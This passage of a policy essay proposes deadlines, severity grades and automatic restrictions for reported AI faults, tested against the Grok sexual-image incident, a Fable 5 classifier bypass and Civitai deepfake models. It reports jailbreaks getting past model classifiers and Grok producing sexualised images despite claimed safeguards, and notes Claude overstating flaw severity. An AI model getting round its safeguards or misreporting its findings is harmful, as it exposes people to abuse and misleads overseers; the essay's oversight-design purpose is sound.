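In a later draft, Anthropic turned these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain scores zero whatever its other features. Otherwise the four scores add up to an initial level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the provider has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades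 AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner can find the flaw.

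This comparison prevents an authority from restricting a model for something that any attacker can already do. But if five providers release models with the same dangerous new ability, each can point to the other four and claim that its own model adds no danger. The desk should therefore grade such models together, against the tools that existed before any of them.

These scales also leave out things that matter for ordinary faults:

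| Scale | What raises the grade | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS basic score | An easy attack that does a lot of damage | Whether anyone is using the flaw, and how many people it affects |
| CISA's four questions | Internet exposure, known attacks, automation and total control | Direct harm to people |
| Anthropic's scale | A new, broad, easy and discoverable method of attack | Faults that hurt people without an attacker |

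Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, so a chatbot that gives parents the wrong drug dose may score zero on it. The proposed levels are instead based on the number of serious harms expected each day if the report is true. A serious harm is a death, a serious injury or something of similar weight, such as a sexual deepfake of a real person.

This number is hard to estimate for a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, so the desk also applies Anthropic's scale for cyberattacks. CJS-4 counts as Critical, CJS-3 as High and CJS-2 as Moderate. If the two methods give different levels, the desk uses the higher one. Biological and chemical weapons would need a similar scale of their own.

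#### Who decides the grade

The provider and the reporter each propose a level, and if they disagree, a technical expert at the desk decides. The expert has half the time allowed for an interim measure, which is 12 hours if either side considers the fault Critical. The higher proposal applies until the expert decides, so a provider can't gain time by arguing for a lower one. If the expert misses the deadline, the higher proposal stands.

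Neither providers nor the people who find flaws should grade the severity of their own cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that providers like to boast about how well their models resist attack, and so have a reason to play down a successful one. Finders can overstate severity, as Claude did when it rated software flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert hear appeals, and that the company's leaders be allowed to overrule the expert if published statistics record that they did so. That is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but when the grade sets legal deadlines, a provider that could overrule the expert could set its own deadlines.

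Anthropic has promised to begin temporary protections against the worst jailbreaks immediately, but only "upon confirmation of severity". It set no time limit for that confirmation, which leaves the same room for delay that General Motors had with its ignition switches.

### The deadlines

All times run from receipt of the report, except the review period, which runs from the start of the restriction. They are in hours and calendar days, so weekends count.

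| | Critical | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms expected | 10 or more a day | From one a week to just under 10 a day | Less than one a week | None |
| Acknowledgement by a person | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 days | 7 days |
| Interim measure | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days | Not required |
| Public notice | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days | With the fix |
| Review of the interim measure | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days | Not required |
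| Fix | 21 days | 30 days | 90 days | Next regular update |
| Final decision | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days | Provider replies within 90 days |

The one-hour acknowledgement deadline requires staff at night. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, so this is realistic for a well-funded desk.

Anthropic switched off two models within about seven hours of the government's order, and turning off one function should be no slower, so the 24-hour limit for an interim measure leaves most of the day for testing the report. The 72-hour limit for High cases matches the three days that CISA gives US agencies to fix the most urgent software flaws. A fault just below the Critical threshold could seriously harm almost 30 people in that time, so the expert should choose the higher level in close cases. The 14-day limit for Moderate cases covers the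 ten working days that EU authorities normally give a firm to respond before they act, and a Moderate fault would be expected to cause fewer than two serious harms in that time.

Public notice of a Critical fault should appear when the restriction starts, because deployers will see that something has stopped working. The week allowed for High cases follows Willis, whose team at Google began naming affected products about a week after each report. Like Google's notices, the notice should leave out technical details that could help an attacker. The 30 days allowed for Moderate cases give the provider time to check the facts, as a US manufacturer can during its 15-day notice period.

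The five-day limit for reviewing an interim measure is meant to prevent a wait like that of John Barchi, the racehorse trainer. Five days is short, but the panel only has to check whether the evidence justifies a temporary restriction.

Anthropic took up to 18 days to improve Fable 5's safeguards and satisfy the government, so 21 days is a demanding but possible limit for a Critical fix. In early 2026, software makers took 90 days or less to fix 80% of the flaws Project Zero reported, and from 2028 it will allow them 30 days. Retraining a model can take longer than any of these limits, but the restriction stays in place if it does, so the delay doesn't expose users to the fault.

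The 45-day deadline for the final decision in a Critical case is based on two existing periods. The EU gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the US road safety regulator took 23 days from its initial decision on DTN's airbag inflators to its recall order. High cases get two more weeks because the evidence is often less clear. The 90-day maximum is the wait the US Supreme Court considered usually acceptable for a suspended banker.

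Several of these numbers come from single cases. The authority should publish how long each stage takes and revise the table after a year.

The table assumes a hosted model. With an open-weight model, the interim measure would apply to the websites that distribute it and the companies that run it as a service. The websites would have to block downloads before the public notice appeared. The provider should also report how widely its fixed version has been adopted.

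### What happens when time runs out

If the authority hasn't decided on an interim measure by the deadline, a restriction starts automatically. The provider must switch off the function named in the report. If the fault affects the model's behaviour in general, the provider must roll back to the previous version, provided that version doesn't have the same fault. Only a named official can order a complete shutdown, because a shutdown can easily do more harm than it prevents.

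The automatic restriction applies only if the desk has reproduced the fault or confirmed an injury. Otherwise, competitors could trigger it by filing reports that a busy desk can't test in time. If the desk hasn't tested a report in time, users get only a warning. But if the provider prevented the test, for example by blocking the desk's account, the restriction applies as though the test had confirmed the fault.

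The provider and the authority must each name a person who can make the decision, and a deputy. If the authority's official hasn't decided after three-quarters of the time allowed (hour 18 in a Critical case), the deputy can decide alone. If the deadline passes without a decision, the case moves automatically to the review panel. A panel member who takes over a late decision should not also hear the provider's objection to it.

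The panel should not be an ordinary court at this stage, because courts are too slow for urgent cases, as Griffiths warned about Ofcom's powers. The provider could still go to court afterwards, but a judge would have to order the restriction lifted, because filing a lawsuit would not lift it automatically.

#### Limits on the restriction

An interim measure lasts 30 days at most. The authority can renew it until the final decision is due, but each time it must give written reasons based on the current evidence. If the authority neither renews the measure nor decides the case, the panel takes over and the measure continues for seven more days, then ends unless the panel renews it. If the provider asks for more time, the measure lasts for those extra days too.

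A dangerous function could therefore come back if both the authority and the panel neglected the case. The alternative is a restriction that could last forever without anyone checking it. The seven days also give the reporter and the public time to complain about the neglect before the restriction ends.

The authority must also give written reasons when it imposes a restriction and hand over the evidence within 24 hours. Anthropic and Amazon reported trouble getting the evidence against them. Wu (2025) quotes a US court's warning that slow administrative decisions can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of "rights and economic opportunities". Public funds should cover the provider's losses from any delay the authority causes.

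### Extensions, pauses and partial fixes

The provider can ask for one extension of the deadline for the fix and one for the final decision. The deadline for the interim measure cannot be extended. The provider must ask before the deadline, name the remaining work and give a finishing date. An extension can last at most half the original period, a limit that Regulation 2026/1755 does not have. Project Zero rarely extended its deadlines, so few providers should need a second extension.

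A deadline is tolled, or paused, only for causes outside the provider's control. If the authority hands over the test results four days late, the provider gets four more days to reply, but it gets no extra time for being slow to find its own documents. The restriction stays in place during any pause.

The hearing and the repair proceed at the same time. Some providers might hesitate to repair a model while disputing the fault, because the repair could look like an admission. Providers should therefore get protection like that in the US Fast Track programme for product recalls, so that fixing a model early doesn't weaken their defence. Providers should keep a copy of the original version for testing.

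Every written argument has a page limit. Regulation 2026/1755 allows 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or around 40,000 words. That length may suit a final decision, but it is too much to read and check during a 12-hour dispute about a grade. The provider and the reporter should each get one page for the grade and ten pages for the review of an interim measure. Test data can go in an annex.

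All deadlines keep running after a partial fix. The provider should install the fix immediately, and the desk then measures how much danger remains. If the fix has reduced the expected harm enough, the case can move to a lower severity level for the later deadlines, which are still counted from the original report. The deadline for the interim measure stays the same. Under this rule, IKEA could have offered its wall-anchoring kits at once without delaying the recall of its dressers.

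### What research on deadlines suggests

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) describes control over timing as a basic way to control government agencies that researchers had largely overlooked. But a deadline alone often doesn't work. According to Sylvester (2024), US agencies missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines that Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total.

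#### Hammer clauses

Congress has sometimes added a "hammer", a consequence that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. The R Street Institute (2018) lists hammer provisions among the common constraints on agencies. A well-known example is in the 1984 amendments to US waste law, which set the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos, 2023).

Under these amendments, the EPA had to decide in stages how companies should treat hazardous waste before putting it in the ground. If the agency missed an early deadline, companies could still use a landfill, but only one with stronger protections and only after certifying that no practical treatment was available. If the EPA had not set a standard for a listed waste by 8 May 1990, companies could no longer put that waste in the ground, with narrow exceptions. Companies that depended on landfills therefore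 had a reason to want the standards on time.

The EPA signed the last group of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline. In 1992, a federal appeals court rejected parts of them, partly because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them. The hammer seems to have got the agency to finish on time, but it couldn't guarantee good standards.

The default in the proposed process resembles a statutory hammer, a consequence that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. Congress could choose that consequence years in advance, but an AI fault may appear in a function that nobody has considered before. Providers should therefore file a list of the functions they can switch off separately, with the time each takes to switch off and the customers who depend on it.

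#### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to adopt target dates for reviewing new drugs. By 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

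Daniel Carpenter and two Harvard colleagues studied what happened to drugs after approval. The Harvard News Office (2008) quoted their finding that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". Carpenter said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) that these drugs were two to three times more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. They were also two to seven times more likely to need a new warning of the most serious kind.

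Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal. Differences between the drugs could also explain the pattern. If reviewers approve straightforward drugs early, more of the difficult ones will remain near the deadline, and these might have caused more problems however long the review took. Still, the risk of hasty decisions is serious enough to affect how an AI authority should use deadlines.

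In the proposed process, the short deadlines apply to temporary restrictions, which the panel can reverse within days. The authority has at least six weeks to make the final decision, and a missed deadline never counts as approval of the model. An official could still rush to clear a dangerous model on the last day to avoid a recorded missed deadline, so a second official should check, within 14 days, any decision to lift a restriction made in the last tenth of the available time. The authority should publish how many decisions it makes just before the deadline and how many of those it later reverses, so that outsiders can look for the pattern Carpenter found.

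Carpenter and colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times. The intake desk would need both staff and deadlines. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, once holidays and training are included. If the desk can test 20 reports a day and receives 25, it will have 150 untested reports after 30 days, however strict its deadlines are.

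When the desk can't keep up, it should test the reports with the highest proposed levels first. Users would then get only warnings about the untested faults, which protect them much less than restrictions would. A law that set these deadlines without paying for the staff would probably lead to many warnings and few restrictions.

### An invented case

Suppose a hosted chatbot has a function that calculates drug doses from a patient's weight. A hospital pharmacist notices that it sometimes confuses pounds with kilograms and tells parents to give a child more than twice the correct dose. The function answers 400,000 questions a day, and about one answer in 20,000 is dangerously wrong, or about 20 a day. The pharmacist assumes that half of these parents follow the advice, estimates ten serious harms a day, and proposes the Critical level.

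| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 (hour 0) | The report reaches the desk, which sends copies to the provider and the authority |
| 18:40 | A desk employee confirms that the report is complete |
| 21:00 (hour 3) | The provider objects to the grade |
| Saturday 02:00 (hour 8) | The desk asks about children's doses in 200 different ways and gets 14 dangerous answers |
| 05:00 (hour 11) | The desk's expert confirms the Critical level |
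| 06:00 (hour 12) | The provider adds a filter and asks the desk to close the case |
| 09:00 (hour 15) | The desk repeats its 200 questions, gets 6 dangerous answers and keeps the case open |
| 12:00 (hour 18) | The authority's named official has not decided, so the deputy can now act alone |
| 18:00 (hour 24) | The deputy has not decided either, so the automatic restriction applies and the decision moves to the panel |
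| 18:20 | The provider switches off the dose function, and the desk publishes a notice |

The provider reasonably objects that most parents check the packet, so only one in ten would follow a wrong answer. That would mean two serious harms a day and a High level, with 72 hours for an interim measure. The expert asks for the provider's records of the previous two days, which contain 40 dangerous answers. In 22 of those conversations, the parent later wrote that they had given the dose. This makes 11 serious harms a day, so the Critical level stands. The provider immediately starts contacting the 22 families. The 24-hour deadline was not extended for the eight hours spent on the dispute.

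The filter, a good-faith attempt at a repair, detects questions that mention pounds but misses those that give only a number. If actual harm falls in line with the desk's tests, the filter reduces it from 11 cases a day to about five. That would be enough for a High grade, but a partial fix can't postpone the interim measure.

The authority then misses its deadline because its official is travelling and the deputy is waiting for legal advice. Under most existing rules, the function would stay on until one of them decided. Here it shuts off automatically 20 minutes after the deadline, while the rest of the chatbot keeps working. Hospitals that used the function return to their own dosing software.

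On Thursday, five days after the restriction began, the review panel hears the provider. The panel has ten pages of argument and the desk's full test results. It restores dose calculations for adults, because the desk found no errors in them, and keeps the function off for children.

On day 14 the provider submits a repaired version. The desk asks it 6,000 questions about children's doses and finds no dangerous answers, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.05%, down from 7%. At that rate, the fault would cause less than one serious harm a week. The panel restores the function for children on condition that the provider keeps monitoring it.

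On day 40 the provider asks for ten more days to finish analyzing how the fault got through its tests. The extension moves the deadline for the final decision to day 55, which harms nobody because the repaired version is already in use. The authority issues its decision on day 52, finding that the fault was real and the repair adequate.

By these figures, the fault seriously harmed about eight children before the provider switched the function off. If the function had stayed on with only the filter until day 14, the number would have been about 69. The provider could have prevented most of the eight cases by switching the function off on Friday evening, when the report arrived. The process allowed this, and a company with a well-prepared duty team might have done it before the desk finished its tests.

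## Testing the design on past cases and spotting failure

If the proposed rules had been in force, Grok's image editing would probably have gone offline at least ten days sooner, and Anthropic's customers might have kept Fable 5. The rules would have achieved much less against a published model. Some of the rules were written in response to these cases, so good results on them prove less than good results on new cases would.

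### Grok's images

We assume that the process was law in Britain and the EU, that it covered xAI as well as X, and that someone reported the fault on 28 December 2025, the day the companies say they learned of it.

The incident would clearly have been graded Critical, the level that starts at ten serious harms a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at users' prompts, so its figure mixes altered photographs of real people, which count as serious harms, with pictures of invented people, which do not. But even if only one image in 1,000 showed a real person, there would be 270 serious harms a day. The New York Times (2026) gives a lower estimate of 1.8 million images, which covers only images of women and would not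 change the grade.

The desk could have reproduced the fault within an hour, using photographs of adult staff who agreed to it. The automatic restriction would then have applied on 29 December, ten days before xAI restricted the @Grok account and 16 days before it restricted the other routes. At the Center's average rate, Grok would have made about 2.7 million fewer sexualised images by 8 January, including about 21,000 that appeared to show children. The gain depends heavily on when someone reports the fault. If the first report had arrived on 5 January, when Ofcom contacted X, the restriction would have come only two days sooner for @Grok and eight days sooner for the other routes.

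In reality, no British or EU authority could have ordered this on 29 December. Ofcom needed a court, and the law it enforces did not cover the creation of these images on the standalone service. The European Commission can order interim measures under the Digital Services Act, but only as part of a case against the platform, and it did not open one until 26 January. It did take the early step of ordering X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*, but that only preserves evidence and doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

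Indonesia acted on 10 January, based on what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called initial findings. The first binding European order came from a Dutch court, in a case brought by Offlimits, a centre that helps victims of online sexual abuse. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were too slow. It sent the companies a formal notice on 4 February, and the court ruled 50 days later, on 26 March. That is quick for a court, but the ruling came 88 days after the companies learned of the problem.

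The design has weak points in this case too. It wouldn't have removed existing images, and Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. The 45-day limit would have required a final decision by 11 February. That looks optimistic, since Canada's Privacy Commissioner needed 147 days. The authority would probably have missed the deadline and passed the case to the review panel, with the function still off.

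People who wanted to edit harmless photographs would also have been worse off. Offlimits could still make a sexualised video of a real person on 9 March, so the desk would have had to keep at least that function off for 70 days or more.

### Fable 5

Suppose the US government had sent Amazon's report to the intake desk at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the time it actually issued its order. If the government had proposed the Critical level and Anthropic had proposed Low, the desk's expert would have had until 5:21 am on Saturday to decide.

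The expert would have given the same requests to other models. When Anthropic later did this, every model it tried could write the same attack demonstration. If the desk had got the same result, the capability gain would have been zero and the grade Low. Fable 5 would then have stayed online, sparing customers the 19-day suspension.

The expert might instead have worried that the bypass was a first step towards the full abilities of Mythos 5, and confirmed the Critical level. The automatic restriction would then have required Anthropic to switch off Fable 5's security work. This would have worked badly, because the company relied on classifiers to recognise such work, and Amazon's method got past them. A rollback would not have helped much either, because the previous model, Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. An official who still believed in the danger would have had to order a full shutdown.

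If Anthropic had won a review within five days, Fable 5 would have come back two weeks earlier than it did. If the company had lost, the model would have stayed off until the desk had tested a fix, and the design would have saved little or no time.

The design could also do worse than the real order. Anthropic disabled both models within about seven hours, whereas the proposed limit allows 24. If the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared, attackers could have had about 17 more hours to use it. An official could act before the limit, but people often use all the time they are given.

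Anthropic also wrote the capability-gain test after this dispute, so its own case unsurprisingly scores well on it. The government could have ignored the intake desk, because export controls are a separate power with no such procedure. The design would have protected Anthropic only if Congress had required the Commerce Department to follow it.

### A published deepfake model

Models of real people on Civitai averaged about 430 downloads each before the site banned them in May 2025. Suppose one gets 20 downloads a day (an invented rate) until it reaches 430, and the woman it depicts reports it on day 10.

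| When the site blocks downloads | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 |
| 24 hours after the report | 220 |
| 72 hours after the report | 260 |
| 14 days after the report | 430 |

A 24-hour deadline leaves 40 fewer copies in circulation than a 72-hour one, but neither affects the 200 copies that people downloaded before the report. The research on Civitai covered downloads from November 2022, so a binding deadline could have removed some models up to 30 months earlier.

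The authority then has to deal with the sites that use such models. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight had manipulated images online, and 22 appeared on pages that linked to a "nudifier" app next to their biography or portrait.

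Most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad, that may never answer an authority's letter. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to place duties on the businesses these sites depend on, such as payment companies, web hosts and search engines. They also want the EU's new ban on nudifier apps, which took effect in early December 2026, to cover the misuse of open-weight models. For such a model, the authority should measure uptake as the share of known hosts and services that have stopped offering it, since nobody can count the private copies.

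### The three cases in days

| Case | What happened | Under the proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, @Grok account | Restricted after 11 days | Off after 1 day |
| Grok, other routes | Restricted after 17 days | Off after 1 day |
| Fable 5, if graded Low | Offline for 19 days | Never offline |
| Fable 5, if an official shut it down and lost the review | Offline for 19 days | Offline for 5 days |
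| Deepfake model on Civitai | Available for up to 30 months | Blocked on the site in 1 to 3 days, but existing copies remain |

### How the process could fail

People who want more time will look for it in the parts of the process that nobody measures. Each kind of failure leaves evidence in the authority's records.

| Failure | Sign in the records | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Graders lower the severity to gain time | Cases drop a level shortly before a deadline | Share of a random sample that outside experts would grade higher |
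| The desk rejects reports as incomplete | The same fault keeps coming back in new reports | Share of rejected reports that the desk later accepts |
| Officials pause the clock often | Pauses cluster just before deadlines | Paused days as a share of all days, and who caused them |
| Extensions become routine | Officials grant nearly every request | Share of deadlines extended |
| Providers declare fixes without tests | Cases close on the day of the announcement | Share of closed cases that passed an independent retest |
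| The authority renews orders without new evidence | The reasons repeat the previous order's | Share of renewals that cite new evidence, and share of orders reversed on review |
| Competitors or governments use reports as weapons | One sender's reports keep failing the desk's tests | Share of each sender's reports that the desk confirms |

The authority should also publish the median time for each stage, counting open cases, and the uptake of each correction. The measured times depend on the starting point. Suppose a researcher reports a fault on 1 March, the desk rejects the report on 5 March, the researcher resubmits it on 10 March, and the authority acts on 12 March. The authority took 11 days to act if the count starts at the first report, but only two if it starts at the second.

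Low grades need outside checks because the person grading may not want to find a problem. Vergnolle found that X gave the spread of child sexual abuse material a low grade because it considered its controls adequate, although it described the subject in the same report as a "highly adversarial area". An outside expert who saw the same facts without X's grade might well have graded it higher.

Grok also shows why a provider's claim to have fixed a problem should be checked. xAI told the Dutch court that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot after X announced its restrictions. The @Grok account had improved, but the chatbot itself still made sexualised images, even after the reporters warned that the people in them had not consented. Offlimits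 made its video on 9 March, the same day the companies denied in writing that Grok could make such images. According to Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026), the court ruled against the companies because they had not shown that their measures worked. It did not have to prove how often the safeguards failed.

Authorities can also make this mistake by accepting a company's letter in place of a test. Social Media Today reported that Indonesia lifted its block on Grok after X sent a letter listing planned improvements, though Indonesia reserved the right to block it again.

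Project Zero extended fewer than 1% of its deadlines, so an authority that extends a third of its deadlines has probably set them badly or become too generous. A low rate of orders reversed on review is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the authority makes good decisions or that the panel approves everything. An auditor has to read a sample of the cases to tell which. Failed reports are also hard to interpret in small numbers. An honest researcher may send three reports and have two fail, so the authority shouldn't penalise a sender on the basis of a handful of reports.

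Publication should be a legal duty because an authority may prefer to withhold an embarrassing number. In its June reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom refused to disclose how much it had collected in online safety fines. It gave the figure to a House of Lords committee four months later.

### Drills, test reports and audits

Records show a failure only after it has affected a real case. Rehearsals can find some failures earlier.

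In a timed drill, the authority orders a provider to switch off one function for a set of test accounts. The order comes without warning, preferably on a weekend night. The clock stops only when testers can no longer reach the function through any app or partner product. In some drills, the authority's own official should be unreachable from the start, to test whether the deputy acts.

An outside auditor can test the intake desk by sending it a seeded test report, which is an invented report about a fault planted in a test copy of a model. The auditor knows the correct grade, but the staff don't know that the report is a test. The auditor stops the case before anyone restricts a real product, and excludes the case from the published statistics. A few such reports are not enough to show that the desk is reliable. If it handles all 20 of 20 reports correctly, its true failure rate could still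 be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it handles all 60 of 60 correctly, which would take a year at five a month, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

The auditor should also pick closed cases at random, compare the recorded times with the original messages, and test the fixes again.

Evidence from other fields suggests that rehearsals work best when people practise the exact task they will have to do. Southmead Hospital in Bristol used models to train its maternity staff to free babies whose shoulders get stuck during birth. Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study compared the years before and after the training, so other improvements may have contributed.

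The results in cybersecurity are mixed. IBM's 2022 survey of data breaches found that a breach cost companies with a response team and a regularly tested plan $2.66 million less on average than companies with neither. Companies that rehearse are probably better run in other ways, which would explain part of the difference. In a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation, sending fake phishing emails and training those who clicked lowered the rate of later mistakes by less than two percentage points.

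Food companies commonly run mock recalls, in which they pick a batch and try to trace where it came from and where it went. There seems to be little good evidence that this makes real recalls faster, but tracing tests expose weaknesses. For a 2009 report, the US health department's inspector general tried to trace 40 food products through every stage of the supply chain and succeeded with only five.

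### Testers, unpaid fines and borders

Short deadlines require people who can test a model at short notice. Ofcom (2026) noted in July that it regulates more than 100,000 companies. When it narrowed its investigation of X in October, it said this would help it make progress in a "timely and efficient way", which suggests that even a large regulator has to choose what to examine. Providers can be short of staff too. According to Vergnolle, Grok's tiny safety team had to cover an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of 2025.

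An authority should publish the proportion of urgent reports it tests before the interim deadline. If that proportion falls, the authority needs more testers. Small countries could run a joint testing desk or rely on each other's test results, while still making their own decisions.

A deadline also needs a consequence that affects the provider, and fines often go unpaid. By October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 online safety fines totalling more than £7 million but had collected only £135,000. The share collected had hardly changed since Hoddinott and Storey reported that Ofcom had recovered £55,000 of more than £3 million.

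Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, explained why collection is hard. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it may have to find the company's owners abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise the debt, and some companies deliberately register where this is difficult. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site just because its owner hasn't paid.

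An unpaid fine can still change a company's behaviour. In December 2025, Ofcom (2025) fined AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks and £50,000 for not answering requests for information. Within two weeks, AVS had added age checks to all its sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Enforcing the Online Safety Act* (2025). MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026) reported in March that AVS had missed the deadline to pay and had not paid further daily penalties either. AVS may have feared a blocking order more than the fine. The authority should therefore record whether a provider corrected the fault separately from whether it paid.

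The largest AI providers have more to lose locally, so they are more likely to go to court than to ignore an order. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on their content moderation and lost because they could not show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

A court's power is also limited. The Dutch court threatened each defendant with a penalty of €100,000 a day but capped it at €10 million, so delay beyond that point adds no further penalty. Its ban on X Corp, the American company, was narrower than its ban on X's European company because the court lacked jurisdiction over some harms outside the Netherlands.

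When a provider is out of reach, an authority needs the power to give orders to companies within its borders, such as app stores, cloud hosts, payment companies and internet providers. These companies may not act without an order. Engadget reported that Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores in January, although 28 women's groups and other organisations had asked them to remove it and both companies' rules prohibit such apps. An order to an app store would stop new downloads, but existing users could keep using the app until the provider switched off the function or internet companies blocked the service.
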